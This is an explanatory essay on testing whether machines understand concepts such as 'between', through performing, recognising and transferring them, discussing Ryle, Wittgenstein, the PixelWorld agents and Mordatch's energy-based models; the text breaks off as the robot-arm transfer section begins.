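# Testing whether a machine understands a concept: performing it, recognising it and transferring it to another system

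## What the three tests ask of a machine

A person understands a concept such as "between" or "container" when, roughly, they can use it properly in cases they have not met before. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than seventy years about whether a machine could understand anything in that sense. One way to make progress is to look at what a machine can do rather than what goes on inside it. Some researchers have proposed testing for three abilities: producing an instance of the concept, recognising instances that others have produced, and using the concept again in a system with different sensors, motors or rules.

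With a red cup and two blue cups on a table, a machine could perform the concept "between" by pushing the red cup until it stands between the blue ones. It could recognise the concept by looking at a table someone else has laid and reporting which cup is between the other two. It could transfer the concept by learning it from moving dots around a screen and then applying it with a robot arm and a cup.

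Researchers have set machines all three kinds of task. *Behavior Is Everything* (Hay, Stark and colleagues, 2018) placed a one-pixel agent in a small grid world. In one task the agent had to find out whether it was between two objects, and in another it had to get between them from elsewhere on the floor. *Concept Learning with Energy-Based Models* (Mordatch, 2018) had a model learn "between" from dots and then reuse the concept to steer a simulated robot arm. *SpatiaLab* (Wasi, Faisal and colleagues, 2026) asked AI models questions about photographs, including one about what sits between a lamp and an armchair.

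### The basic terms

A concept is a reusable rule or category that applies to an open-ended range of cases. Hay and colleagues define it as knowledge "abstracted from one context for reuse in new contexts". A machine that has stored the fact that the salt stands between the pepper and the mustard knows something about one table, but "between" also applies to towns on a railway line, pixels, and cups that nobody has made yet. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) distinguishes between learning a concept, generalising it to new instances, and grounding it, which means connecting it to something outside the system of concepts, such as perception or bodily action.

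Under a behavioural criterion, a system counts as understanding a concept based on what it does, regardless of what goes on inside it. School examinations work this way, since examiners judge pupils by their answers and can't observe their thinking.

Performing means producing an instance of a concept or bringing one about; many papers call this "generating". *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) defines intelligence solely as the ability to generate more instances of a concept when given some. If judges, human or automated, cannot reliably tell a set Ŝ of instances the machine made from a set S of genuine ones, within a small tolerance ε, the machine is "ε-intelligent" in that concept. For "between", S would hold arrangements in which one cup stands between two others, and Ŝ would hold the machine's attempts. The judge must be able to tell good arrangements from bad ones, so a test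 of performing always relies on some recognising by the judge.

Recognising means telling instances of a concept from non-instances, or picking out the things that satisfy it. Researchers also call it "identifying", "detecting" or "classifying". A machine that guesses has an even chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly ("is the red cup between the blue ones?"), but is much less likely to pick the right three cups from a crowded table.

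Many current tests of recognising are given to language models. A language model is a neural network trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, and many models now accept pictures too. These models have improved quickly on the simplest relations. In 2023 the best of them still struggled to say whether one object in a picture was to the left of another or above it, but *Lost in Space?* (2026) found GPT-5 and the larger Qwen models close to perfect on a set of such questions.

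A demonstration is an example event from which a machine is to learn a concept, or in which it is to recognise one. Mordatch's model typically got only five per concept, according to OpenAI's *Learning concepts with energy functions* (2018). A demonstration of "between" might be a short clip in which a dot slides into the gap between two others. Nothing in the clip indicates that the gap is the important part, so the learner has to work out that it matters more than the dot's colour, its speed or whether the other two dots are level with each other.

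Embodiment covers the sensors, motors and physical form, real or simulated, through which a system perceives and acts. Hay and colleagues deliberately gave their agent a very limited embodiment. It sees only a window of three by three pixels centred on itself, and it can move up, down, left or right and send one of two signals to report success or failure. It has no map, so if two objects are more than a step away, it has to move towards each in turn to check whether it is between them. A camera above the table could capture the same relation in a single image. Vicarious' *From Action to Abstraction* (2018), the company's own account of the work, describes a similar routine for containment, in which the agent looks for a wall on its right, then for one on its left, and then signals that it is inside something.

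Transfer means using a concept learned in one system or setting in a different one, and some cases are harder than others. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) counts it as a change of embodiment when the same goal calls for a different grasp or motion on another body, but not when the same robot meets new lighting or learns a new task. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) further distinguishes cases where the new robot can keep the old motion and only has to work its joints differently from cases where it has to reach the same goal in another way. For example, an arm with a gripper can lift the red cup and set it down in the gap, but a wheeled robot with only a bumper has to push the cup there, or perhaps leave it where it is and push one of the blue cups round to the far side.

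### False passes and false failures

Each of these tests can go wrong in two ways. A system can pass without the understanding the test is meant to detect (a false pass), or it can have that understanding and fail for some other reason (a false failure).

The simplest way for a machine to pass a test without understanding the concept is by luck. The multiple-choice questions in *SpatiaLab* have four options, so a system that picks at random gets about a quarter of them right. Adding questions makes a lucky pass less likely, since the chance of guessing ten in a row is about one in a million. But more questions don't help if the machine has learned a wrong rule that happens to give the right answers. If the two fixed dots are equally far from the middle of the screen in all five demonstrations, a machine could learn "go to the middle of the screen" and pass every test of "between" until somebody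 moved the dots.

Language offers another way through. Asked what stands between a lamp and an armchair, a model might answer "a side table" without consulting the picture, because lamps, armchairs and side tables keep company in text. *SpatialChain* (2026), a test of whether models' spatial answers really rest on the image, gives some reason to take this seriously. Claude 4.6, an older model from Anthropic, was right 93 per cent of the time about what was in front of what, but only 76 per cent of the time about "left of" and 83 per cent about "right of". The explanation that *SpatialChain* offers is that a model can often recover "in front of" from the words that tend to occur together, while left and right require a careful look. (The same model's perfect scores on "behind" and "next to" rest on three and eight examples, which is too few to lean on.)

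A machine can just as easily fail a test of a concept it understands. A robot arm may move towards the right spot but drop the cup on the way. In the grid world of Hay and colleagues, the agent earned its full reward only if it both brought the concept about and signalled that it had, within a limited number of steps. An agent that got between the two objects but did not signal, or arrived a step too late, would have missed the full reward. The meaning of "between" is also open to dispute. If the red cup stands a hand's breadth off the line joining the blue ones, a machine could reasonably classify it as between them and still be marked down by a strict examiner.

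The human scores in *SpatiaLab* show how large the effect of format can be. People answered 87.57 per cent of the questions correctly when they were multiple-choice, and 64.93 per cent when they had to answer in their own words. The questions cover thirty kinds of spatial task, not only "between". Removing the four options doesn't make people much worse at understanding space, so most of their drop comes from the change of format. The best models in that study, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 54.93 per cent on multiple-choice questions and 40.93 per cent in their own words. Some of their drop may also come from the format.

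### Necessary, sufficient, or only evidence

People who propose tests like these can be making different claims, and they don't always say which. Vicarious calls detecting a concept and bringing it about "two essential abilities that make up conceptual understanding", which sounds like a claim about what understanding consists of. OpenAI writes that an agent's learning to act on a concept in different contexts "roughly translates to the development of a conceptual understanding of simple things". This could mean that the behaviour is enough for understanding or, more loosely, that it is a good sign of it.

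It helps to distinguish three claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* draws similar distinctions for behavioural tests of intelligence in general.

If the abilities are necessary for understanding "between", anything that understands the concept must have them. A single false failure, in which something understands the concept but fails a test, is enough to refute this claim. For example, someone who cannot move their limbs can understand "between" but cannot push a cup into a gap. A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. It would be odd to credit a system with the concept if it could neither produce nor recognise an instance in any way, whatever body or help it had.

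To claim that the abilities are sufficient is to claim that anything with them understands. One false pass would refute this, and philosophers have a stock example. Ned Block imagined a creature, now known as Blockhead, that runs on a look-up table with a stored response to every input it could meet in its life. It would behave just like a person, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. Defenders of behavioural tests can reply that no such creature could exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Drew McDermott's calculation that a table for a conversation of only fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold.

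That reply is much weaker for a test of one concept in a small world. On a grid of ten squares by ten, three objects that fill one square each can stand in 100 × 99 × 98 = 970,200 different arrangements. A table with the correct answer for each would fit on a phone. So anyone who claims that success with "between" is sufficient for understanding it should use test cases that no list made beforehand could include, with new objects, new scales and new bodies. This is much of the reason for adding transfer to the other two abilities.

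The third claim is only that passing is evidence. It asks for less, and it survives the odd counterexample. How strong the evidence is depends on how often the test errs in each direction:

odds of understanding after a pass = odds before × P(pass | understands) ÷ P(pass | does not understand)

The numerator is one minus the rate of false failures, and the denominator is the rate of false passes. Suppose that nine in ten systems that understand "between" pass a test, and so do three in ten of those that don't. A pass then multiplies the odds that a system understands by three, so someone who began at even odds ends at three to one. If the test's makers revise it so that only three in a hundred of the systems that don't understand pass, a pass multiplies the odds by thirty. The stricter claims are limiting cases. Passing is sufficient for understanding if false passes never happen, and necessary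 if false failures never happen.

The numbers in that example are invented, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure the real ones. Measuring the rate of false passes would require a collection of machines already known not to understand "between", but whether a machine understands is what is in dispute. The rate of false failures is a little easier to measure, because one can give the test to people, as Wasi and colleagues did.

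### How this differs from Turing's imitation game

The best-known behavioural test of a machine is much broader than these three. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) described a parlour game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with an unseen man and woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often. The version that later became standard requires the interrogator to tell a machine from a person. Turing also predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that these figures were part of his prediction, not the test's pass mark.

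In Turing's imitation game, the interrogator judges a whole conversation by its resemblance to a human being's. A test of "between" covers only one concept, and whether the cup is in the gap is usually a matter of fact. A machine may do better in Turing's game by giving wrong answers, and he expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic to avoid being identified. The interrogator also could not have asked it to move a cup, since under Turing's rules "the interrogator cannot demand practical demonstrations".

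UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports an experiment by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen in which interrogators took GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, for the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to play a particular character. Without those instructions, the figure was 36 per cent. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. A single verdict of "human" also doesn't show how uneven a machine's abilities can be. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) scores models on grid puzzles sorted by concept. One model, Gemma4-31B, reached 80 per cent on puzzles about the centre of something, 75 per cent on "above" and "below", and only 44 per cent on "same" and "different".

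Turing's paper also describes a two-person version of his game that is closer to the concept test. He remarks that examiners already use it, in the form of the oral examination, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, an examiner questions a machine about one line of a sonnet, asking whether "a winter's day" would do as well as a summer's. The examiner stays on one subject and keeps changing the case until memorised answers no longer work.

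Opinions divide on what a machine would show by passing such an examination on "between". One view is that understanding a concept is simply being able to use it, so a machine with the full range of abilities understands it. Another is that understanding needs a body, because words like "between" get their meaning from perceiving things and acting on them. A third is that behaviour cannot settle the matter, since a system might give all the right answers by following rules that mean nothing to it. John Searle's Chinese room illustrates this with a man who answers questions in a language he does not understand.

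## The view that understanding a concept is being able to use it

The idea that understanding is a practical ability took its modern form in the 1940s, as an attack on a rival view of intelligence. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) argued that this rival view, which he named the "intellectualist legend", could not be true. It holds that anyone who does something intelligently first calls a rule to mind and then carries it out. A cook, for example, would silently run through the recipe before touching a pan.

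### Knowing how

Some of Ryle's objections come from everyday life. A wit can make good jokes and spot bad ones without having a recipe for either, and people argued soundly long before Aristotle wrote down rules of argument. The objection he thought crucial is a regress. A person can be clever or stupid in calling a rule to mind. For example, a man about to rescue a swimmer might think of a cooking recipe. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of picking the right rule, that earlier act would require another before it, and nobody could begin.

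Even knowing the right rule would not be enough to understand a concept, because rules are general and someone still has to apply them. For example, the rule "to put a cup between two others, set it on the line that joins them" leaves open how far off the line is too far. A second rule about distances would leave something else open, so at some point a person has to be able to apply a rule without another rule to guide them.

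Ryle also required more than the right result. A clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but he called neither intelligent. To be intelligent is "not merely to satisfy criteria, but to apply them", which means being ready to notice mistakes, correct them and build on what worked. One success proves little. If a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we find out whether it was luck by seeing whether he can do it again when the wind gets up or the target moves, and whether he can advise the man next to him. A drunkard may make a brilliant chess move by chance, but most of his other moves break the rules and he can't explain the good one. So before crediting anyone with a skill, Ryle wanted "a modest assemblage of heterogeneous performances". A machine that correctly answered a hundred questions about "between", all in the same format, would not meet this requirement,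 because its performances would all be of one kind.

Ryle also thought that performing and recognising go together. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch shows it by tying one, but also by applauding another person's correct movements or working out what went wrong in a bad knot. He wrote that "understanding is a part of knowing how", and that a competent critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew. He treated the ability to explain as separate, since a sailor boy may tie knots and judge other people's without being able to describe in words how to tie them. He also held that the critic needs some competence but not as much as the performer, since a good drama critic may be a poor actor. Ryle supports these claims about people with familiar examples and no experiments, and they do not establish that the abilities will occur together in a machine.

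In *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a builder who calls out "Slab!" and an assistant who has learnt to bring a slab at that call. The word may bring a picture of a slab to the assistant's mind, but its purpose is to get a slab to the builder. If the assistant acts on the call as he should, it is hard to see what understanding he still lacks. With different training, though, the same pointing and naming would have produced a different understanding, much as a rod is a brake lever only when it is connected to the rest of the brake.

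In Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, a man watches someone write 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 and suddenly says that he can go on. A formula may have come to mind when he understood, but it could also come to someone who didn't know how to use it. Wittgenstein concludes that the word "understands" is closely related to "can". Another of his examples shows how a test can miss a misunderstanding. A pupil who has learnt to add two writes the right numbers up to 1,000 and then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, convinced that he is doing the same thing as before. A test that stopped at 1,000 would not have revealed his mistake.

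### Sorting and inferring

Later philosophers turned these remarks into a thesis about concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that, on this thesis, having the concept of a cat amounts to being able to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. To have the concept "between", a person would need to sort arrangements of cups correctly and to see that if the red cup is between the two blue ones, neither blue cup is between the other two.

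Michael Dummett, one of the thesis's best-known defenders, argued for it with a regress similar to Ryle's. People who learn a second language may understand its words by translating them into their first. They cannot understand their first language by translating it into some earlier language of the mind, because they would then need a way to understand that earlier language. Supposing that a word brings an image to mind does not help either, because an image of a red cup in a gap could stand for "between", "cup" or "red", and connecting it with the right word takes a further ability.

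Most cognitive scientists nevertheless think of concepts as mental representations, meaning symbols or structures in the mind that stand for things. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as the standard view and the ability view as the alternative that it displaced. Part of the reason is that people can combine old concepts into any number of new thoughts. Representations that combine like words would explain how, whereas a bare list of abilities leaves it unexplained. (The philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Having Concepts*, thought the sorting-and-inferring thesis had dominated his field for decades and set out to refute it.)

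Bulov (2023), in *Metaphysics of concepts*, offers a version of the ability view that accepts that the abilities may well depend on representations, but denies that the representations are themselves the concept. Bulov also requires more than one ability. Someone might chat easily about tomtits, always mentioning their black heads and yellow bands, but believe that they are mammals. Bulov would deny that she has the concept, because she cannot categorise tomtits properly. On his account, a concept consists of several abilities plus a "managing" ability that coordinates them. He argues for the managing ability from experiments in which people respond faster when one task follows another that involves the same or a related concept, which suggests to him that something holds each set of abilities together. The experiments seem to fit other explanations too, such as strong links between the abilities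 without a managing ability. But the demand for coordination is reasonable, and it bears on any machine that passes two tests by two separate means.

In *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence*, the philosopher Alva Noë widens the thesis beyond sorting and inferring to cover action, which includes making things. He holds that people exercise concepts in judging, in perceiving and directly in action, and that none of these is more basic than the others. A dog walker who shortens the leash as another dog comes near shows an understanding of dogs without stopping to form a judgement. For Noë, concepts are skills for getting access to what is there.

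Some people who tie understanding to ability would not go that far. *Understanding Not Know How (2018)* argues that understanding why something is so involves the cognitive abilities found in ordinary factual knowledge, not practical skills. Someone who extended that argument to the concept "between" could accept a test of sorting cups without also requiring a test of moving them.

### PixelWorld

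The philosophers write about people and do not explain how to give a machine the abilities in question. Hay and colleagues tried to give a machine such abilities in 2018. They started from the idea of a sensorimotor contingency, which Noë defines as a pattern in how sensation changes with movement. For example, if you lean to one side, a nearby cup shifts further across your view than a distant one. You use your familiarity with such patterns when you explore a room.

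Vicarious, the company where Hay and colleagues worked, describes mastery of containment as a broad set of abilities: identifying containers, telling them apart from other things, putting things in, taking things out, and anticipating what will happen. Hay and colleagues trained machines to do two things, detect that a concept is present and bring it about. They sided with Noë by keeping the sorting part of the sorting-and-inferring thesis and replacing inferring with doing.

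Their grid world, PixelWorld, measures 20 by 37 squares and has a floor and a few objects made of pixels, such as lines, blobs and containers. Simple physics stops things from passing through one another and lets the agent push some of them. The agent sees only a three-by-three area, so it has to move around even to discover that there is a second object.

To train the agents, Hay and colleagues needed many examples of each concept and a reliable way of marking them. They wrote both in logic. For the task of getting into a container, one expression generated the scenes. It called for a blue floor with two white objects on it, one a container and the other not, and the agent somewhere between them. A mirror-image expression put the container on the other side. Another expression, the concept filter, defined success:

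∃x. container(x) ∧ inside-supported(self, x)

In words, the agent is inside a container and resting on it. A program then produced random scenes that fitted this description. Hay and colleagues made 96 such datasets, each covering one concept to detect or bring about. The logical definition settles borderline cases, but an agent can learn only its designers' definition of a container.

In a detecting task, the agent gained a point for the correct signal, lost a point for the wrong one, and got nothing if it ran out of time. In a bringing-about task, it got the full reward only if it both achieved the concept and signalled that it had. To speed up learning, it got part of the reward just for achieving the concept. Signalling success too early ended the attempt and earned nothing, so even the bringing-about task required a little recognising, because the agent had to know when to stop.

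### One agent that checks and one that searches

An agent that learned each concept from scratch would have to rediscover walls and corners every time. Hay and colleagues first trained routines for simple concepts, then let later agents call them, as one computer program calls another. An agent could hand control to a routine until it sent its signal, and could also check the last signal each routine had sent. For example, a routine for finding a right-hand corner would move the agent and record whether it had found one.

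The agent that looks for a wall on each side to check whether it is contained uses three such routines. One moves the agent down until it rests on something, another tests for a corner on the right, and the third tests for a corner on the left.

The searching agent has a harder job. It starts on the floor between two objects, one an intact container and the other with a hole in it. In the run that Vicarious describes, it spends its first dozen steps climbing into the object on its right. It tests for the right-hand corner and doesn't find one, because the hole is there. So it climbs out, crosses to the object on the left, gets in, checks, and signals success. The agent applies a standard to its own position, finds that it has fallen short, and corrects itself, which is a small example of what Ryle asked for and the clock lacks.

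Hay and colleagues compared agents that had no earlier routines with agents that could use them. For some of the latter, the researchers picked routines by hand to suit the concept. Others had a larger set shared across a group of concepts and had to work out which routines were useful. For the detecting tasks, the researchers also included an image network, a small neural network that saw the entire scene at once but could not act in it. Half the scenes in each detecting task were positive, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

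| | Detecting (per cent correct) | Bringing about (per cent successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Image network, sees whole scene | 79.9 | not possible |
| Agent without earlier routines | 74.5 | 52.7 |
| Agent with hand-picked routines | 84.9 | 74.5 |
| Agent with a common set of routines | 80.2 | 75.0 |

Agents with the earlier routines did better than agents without them on 14 of the 16 bringing-about tasks, and improved most on tasks that required several steps in order. In one detecting task, the agent had to report whether there were one or two objects to its right. Without routines it scored 52.6 per cent, hardly better than guessing, because it never went to look for the second object. With hand-picked routines it learned to climb over the first object and look beyond it, and scored 90.4 per cent, although it sometimes got stuck in a hollow on the way. In the searching task with the broken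 container, the agent scored 48.4 per cent without routines and 82.0 per cent with hand-picked ones.

The comparison with the image network is much less clear. The network's average is about the same as that of the agents with the common set, and five points below that of the agents with hand-picked routines. The agents did clearly better at telling containers from lookalikes, such as containers with holes. Their advantage was even larger when the question was whether an object would move if pushed, because in the harder versions of that task the opening scene gave little clue to the answer, and an agent could push the object and see. The advantage shrank when the task was to distinguish objects by shape or position, such as telling containers from other kinds of object or judging whether an object was resting on the floor. According to Vicarious, the image network did better on some of these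 concepts and worse on others. These differences are mostly visible in a picture, so a network that receives the whole picture doesn't need to move around to detect them.

The scores are also somewhat flattering, because Hay and colleagues trained each system five times from different random starting points and reported the best test result. For the hand-picked routines, they tried up to three selections per concept and again reported the best. The table therefore shows what each method could reach with some luck, not what it would usually do, and a five-point lead over the image network is weak evidence of a real advantage. The agents with routines also had more training overall, which the researchers acknowledge, but they argue that using past experience was the point.

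The image network was tiny even for 2018, and machine vision has improved greatly since, as the near-perfect scores in *Lost in Space?* show. PixelWorld therefore gives no reason to think that a system must act to recognise spatial concepts. It better supports the narrower conclusion that acting helps when the information is out of sight or can be found only by pushing something.

### How much the two abilities shared

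Vicarious presents detecting a situation and bringing it about as two parts of one conceptual understanding, but the training doesn't by itself support that. Each task had its own reward and its own top-level network, so strictly, one agent learned to get into containers and another learned to tell whether it was in one. Similarly, if a laboratory trained one machine to spot forged banknotes and another to print banknotes, nobody would infer that either ability had come from the other.

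The record of which routines each agent called gives the claim some support. In the example that Hay and colleagues trace in detail, the searching agent called seven of the 26 routines in the common set, two that detect something and five that bring something about. The checking agent called three, all among the searcher's seven. Both agents used the test for a right-hand corner, the checker to confirm the container and the searcher to rule out the broken one. Each task also drew on both kinds of routine, since the checker used a bringing-about routine to get down to a surface and the searcher used detecting routines to find out whether it had arrived.

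The agents depended on these routines. When Hay and colleagues took away the basic moves, so that an agent could act only by calling a routine, the scores hardly changed. With hand-picked routines, the score for detecting a concept fell from 84.9 to 82.7 per cent and the score for bringing it about fell from 74.5 to 71.6 per cent. Neither score fell with the common set.

The searcher and the checker, though, shared the ability to find corners and surfaces, and neither called the other's finished routine. Unlike the two banknote machines, they were built from the same parts, but this does not show that one ability gave rise to the other. A more direct test would be to reward an agent only for detecting containment, then see whether it could get inside a container without further training. Another would be to disable the right-hand corner routine and see whether both abilities failed.

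By Bulov's standard, PixelWorld has the subordinate abilities but no manager for containment as a whole. Each top-level network coordinates the routines for its own task, and nothing coordinates the two tasks. Ryle would probably also have objected that someone with a real skill goes on learning while using it, whereas these networks had finished learning before the test began. Hay and colleagues acknowledge that they only asked an agent to bring about a concept where this was possible, so no agent learned to report that it couldn't be done. A searcher placed between two broken containers has no way to report that there is nothing to get into, as a child who understood containers soon would.

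All of this is consistent with the ability view of understanding. Its defenders can say that the agents had a few of the relevant abilities, loosely connected, and so had a small part of the concept. A model would come closer to Ryle's idea of a single know-how, exercised in both performing and recognising, if the same learned component did both. Mordatch designed his model this way in the same year.

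## One model that identified, produced and transferred simple concepts

Mordatch trained a single neural network both to produce instances of a concept and to recognise them. The network takes in a scene and returns one number, called the energy, which is zero when the scene satisfies a concept and larger when it doesn't. To produce an instance of the concept, a computer alters the scene until the energy is low. To recognise an instance, it leaves the scene alone and looks for the objects that make the energy low. (The name comes from physics, where things tend to settle into states of low energy, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.)

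When one network both recognises and produces concepts, it is easy to train it only to recognise a concept and then test whether it can produce an example of it. Mordatch ran this experiment, which was missing from PixelWorld, for one simple concept.

### The energy function

Mordatch writes the energy as E(x, a, w). The scene, x, consists of objects in a flat simulated world, each with a position, a colour and a shape. Since a demonstration is an event, x includes both the starting arrangement and what happens next. The attention, a, weights each object by how much it matters to the concept. The concept code, w, is a list of numbers that selects one of the concepts the network can represent. With one code, the network measures how far a scene is from showing "between", and with another, how far an object is from being red. According to OpenAI, the network can accept any number of objects,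 so the same function can score a scene with three dots or with ten.

If two of the three inputs stay fixed, the computer can search for the third:

performing: x* = argminₓ E(x, a, w)

recognising: a* = argminₐ E(x, a, w)

inferring the concept: w* = argmin_w Σᵢ E(xᵢ, aᵢ, w)

Here "argminₓ" means "the x that makes the energy smallest", and the sum in the last line runs over the demonstrations, usually five events, each marked with the objects that mattered. A test begins with that line, as the computer searches for the code that gives all the demonstrations a low energy, without changing the network. The computer then receives the starting arrangement of a new event and must identify which objects matter and predict where they will end up.

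In a two-page 2019 version of the work, Mordatch describes each event with two codes, one for what happens and one for what it happens to. In "be in the centre of the square", one code stands for being in the centre and the other for the square. Any code can fill either role, so the code that picks out red objects in one event could make an object turn red in another.

The search is a form of gradient descent. The gradient of the energy, ∇E, points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so the computer takes a small step the opposite way and repeats:

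x ← x − η∇ₓE(x, a, w) + noise

The number η sets the step size. The noise is a small random nudge that helps the search explore and lets it reach different instances of the same concept on different runs. Mordatch's paper prints a plus sign before the gradient, but that would increase the energy. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026), a tutorial on models of this kind, gives the step with the minus sign needed to lower the energy.

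### A toy version of "between"

A toy example, with no noise and a much simpler energy function than Mordatch's network, is small enough to work through by hand. Two blue dots are at (0,0) and (4,0), and the energy of a red dot is its squared distance from their midpoint, (2,0).

Suppose the red dot starts at (1,3). Its energy is (1 − 2)² + 3² = 10, and the gradient there is (−2, 6). With a step size of 0.25, the computer subtracts (−0.5, 1.5) and moves the dot to (1.5, 1.5), where the energy is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5. Another step moves it to (1.75, 0.75), where the energy is 0.625. Each step halves the distance to the midpoint, so the dot soon settles in the gap. With the plus sign, the first step would have moved the dot to (0.5, 4.5) and raised the energy to 22.5.

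To test recognition, we can add a third blue dot at (0,6), put the red dot at (2,0), and ask which pair of blue dots the red dot is between. The scene now stays fixed while the attention changes. Attending to the dots at (0,0) and (4,0) gives an energy of 0. The pair at (0,0) and (0,6) has its midpoint at (0,3) and gives 13, and the pair at (4,0) and (0,6) has its midpoint at (2,3) and gives 9. The correct pair, (0,0) and (4,0), has the lowest energy.

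With three pairs, the computer can try them all. In a crowded scene, it's better to adjust the attention weights gradually, using the same kind of descent. If the toy starts with equal weight on all three blue dots, its target is their average position, about (1.33, 2), and the energy is about 4.4. Descent lowers the weight on the dot at (0,6) and raises the other two, so the target moves towards (2,0).

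The toy has no concept code yet, but one is easy to add. Let w be the position the red dot should have, as a fraction of the distance from the first blue dot to the second, so 0.5 is the midpoint. Five demonstrations that all end at (2,0) give w = 0.5 and a total energy of zero.

A red dot at (1,0) is between the first two blue dots, but the toy gives it an energy of 1, the same as a dot at (2,1), which is off the line. The toy has learned "midpoint" instead of "between". More varied demonstrations would not fix this, because each of the toy's codes can only stand for a single point, and "between" covers a whole stretch of line. If the five red dots end at 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 along the line, the best value of the code w is still 0.5, which leaves a total energy of 2.5. A better energy function would add the red dot's distances to the two blue dots, subtract the distance between the blue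 dots, and square the result. This energy is zero everywhere on the line segment between the blue dots and nowhere else. Mordatch used a neural network partly because a network can learn functions of many shapes, including one like this, without anybody writing them down.

The flaw would also be easy to miss. If the toy is asked to put a red dot between two blue ones, it correctly puts the dot at the midpoint. If it is asked which pair the dot at (1,0) is between, the energies are 1, 10 and 10, so it still picks the right pair. It goes wrong only if it is asked whether the dot at (1,0) is between that pair at all, and a yes requires an energy near zero. When one function does both jobs, a mistake in it affects both, so success at performing and success at recognising are not two independent pieces of evidence that the function is right.

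### Training the network

An untrained network assigns arbitrary energies to scenes, so Mordatch trained it with two objectives. One teaches the network which scenes should have low energy by making the demonstrated events as probable as possible. It treats the probability of a scene as proportional to exp(−E), so lower energy means higher probability. In the toy example, the red dot would be about 1,800 times as likely to be near (1.5, 1.5), where the energy is 2.5, as near (1,3), where it is 10, because exp(10 − 2.5) is about 1,808.

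Simply lowering the energy of the demonstrations would not do, since a network that gave every scene an energy of zero would satisfy that perfectly. But probabilities have to add up to one, so making the demonstrations more probable also means making other outcomes less probable. In practice, the computer runs its own search from the same starting arrangement. Training lowers the energy where the demonstration ended and raises it where the search ended, until the two agree. The objective has a part for performing and a part for recognising:

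−log p(x¹, a | x⁰, w) = −log p(x¹ | a, wₓ) − log p(a | x⁰, wₐ)

Here x⁰ is the starting arrangement, x¹ is what follows, wₓ is the code for what happens, and wₐ is the code for what it happens to. Leaving out one of the two parts gives a network trained for a single ability.

The other objective is about the search. The computer can take only a limited number of steps, and a low-energy arrangement is no use if the search can't get to it in time. So training also shapes the energy to make a short search end in a good place. It does this by reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the outcomes that the search actually reaches (q) and those that the energy makes probable (p). Dai and Du give the formula:

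KL(q ‖ p) = average energy under q − entropy of q + log Z

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and log Z does not depend on where the search ends. The divergence is therefore smaller when the outcomes are low in energy and varied. Variety matters for a concept like "between", because a search that always ended at the midpoint would find only one of its many instances.

### What carried over from recognising to performing

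Mordatch tested the model on colours, shapes, spatial relations, distances, events in time and small quantities. For most of these, the evidence is pictures and videos of the model behaving sensibly. With "closest" and "farthest", for instance, the model could attend to the object nearest to another and could also move an object until it was the nearest.

The experiment on single-ability training has numerical results for only one concept, absolute position, meaning a particular place in the scene. Mordatch trained one model only to perform the concept, another only to recognise it, and a third to do both, then measured each model's error on both abilities.

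| Trained on | Error in performing | Error in recognising |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.621 | 0.698 |
| Performing only | 0.006 | 0.061 |
| Recognising only | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.007 | 0.001 |

The model trained only to recognise a position could also produce it, with an error of 0.016, compared with 0.621 for an untrained model. This was about 98 per cent of the improvement gained by training a model to produce positions directly. Training a model to produce positions brought about 91 per cent of the possible improvement in recognising them, but its error of 0.061 was still about sixty times that of the model trained to recognise them.

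One plausible reason for the difference is that a model learning to recognise a position is trained on objects scattered across the scene and has to learn which places have low energy. It can then put an object in the right place by moving it towards lower energy. A model learning only to perform is given the relevant object from the start, so it gets no practice in ignoring the others.

OpenAI's post about the work says that models trained on both abilities "performed better on each single operation" than models trained on one, but the table doesn't show this. The joint model had a slightly higher error than the specialist on performing (0.007 against 0.006) and the same error on recognising (0.001). All of these errors are close to zero, so joint training could hardly have reduced them, and OpenAI may have had other results in mind. The table better supports another remark in the post,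 that a model trained only on recognising "performs well on generation". In the 2019 version, Mordatch writes that each single-ability model did much better on the other ability than a baseline of two separately trained networks. In the table, the single-ability models beat only the untrained model by a wide margin.

These results are still the most direct evidence that learning one ability can also give a model the other. Hay and colleagues had shown only that their two kinds of agent used some of the same routines. But absolute position is about the easiest concept to test. It involves one object at a time and no relations, and a single low point in the energy is exactly right for it, whereas for "between" a single low point would repeat the mistake in the toy example. A similar table for "between" or "square" would have been much more informative.

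Mordatch also compared the concept codes and found that the code the computer inferred from events about recognising objects of a certain colour matched the code for turning objects that colour. Codes for other kinds of event showed a similar correlation. A large enough network could hold two unrelated skills under separate codes, so the match suggests that the model represented red in the same way whether it was finding red things or turning things red. A shared code is a reasonable candidate for what Bulov wanted, something to hold the abilities in a concept together.

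### From dots to a robot arm

To test transfer, Mordatch applied an energy function learned from dots on a plane to a simulated robot arm in three dimensions. Unlike the dots, which could change position directly, the arm had to obey simulated physics and could move only by working its joints.

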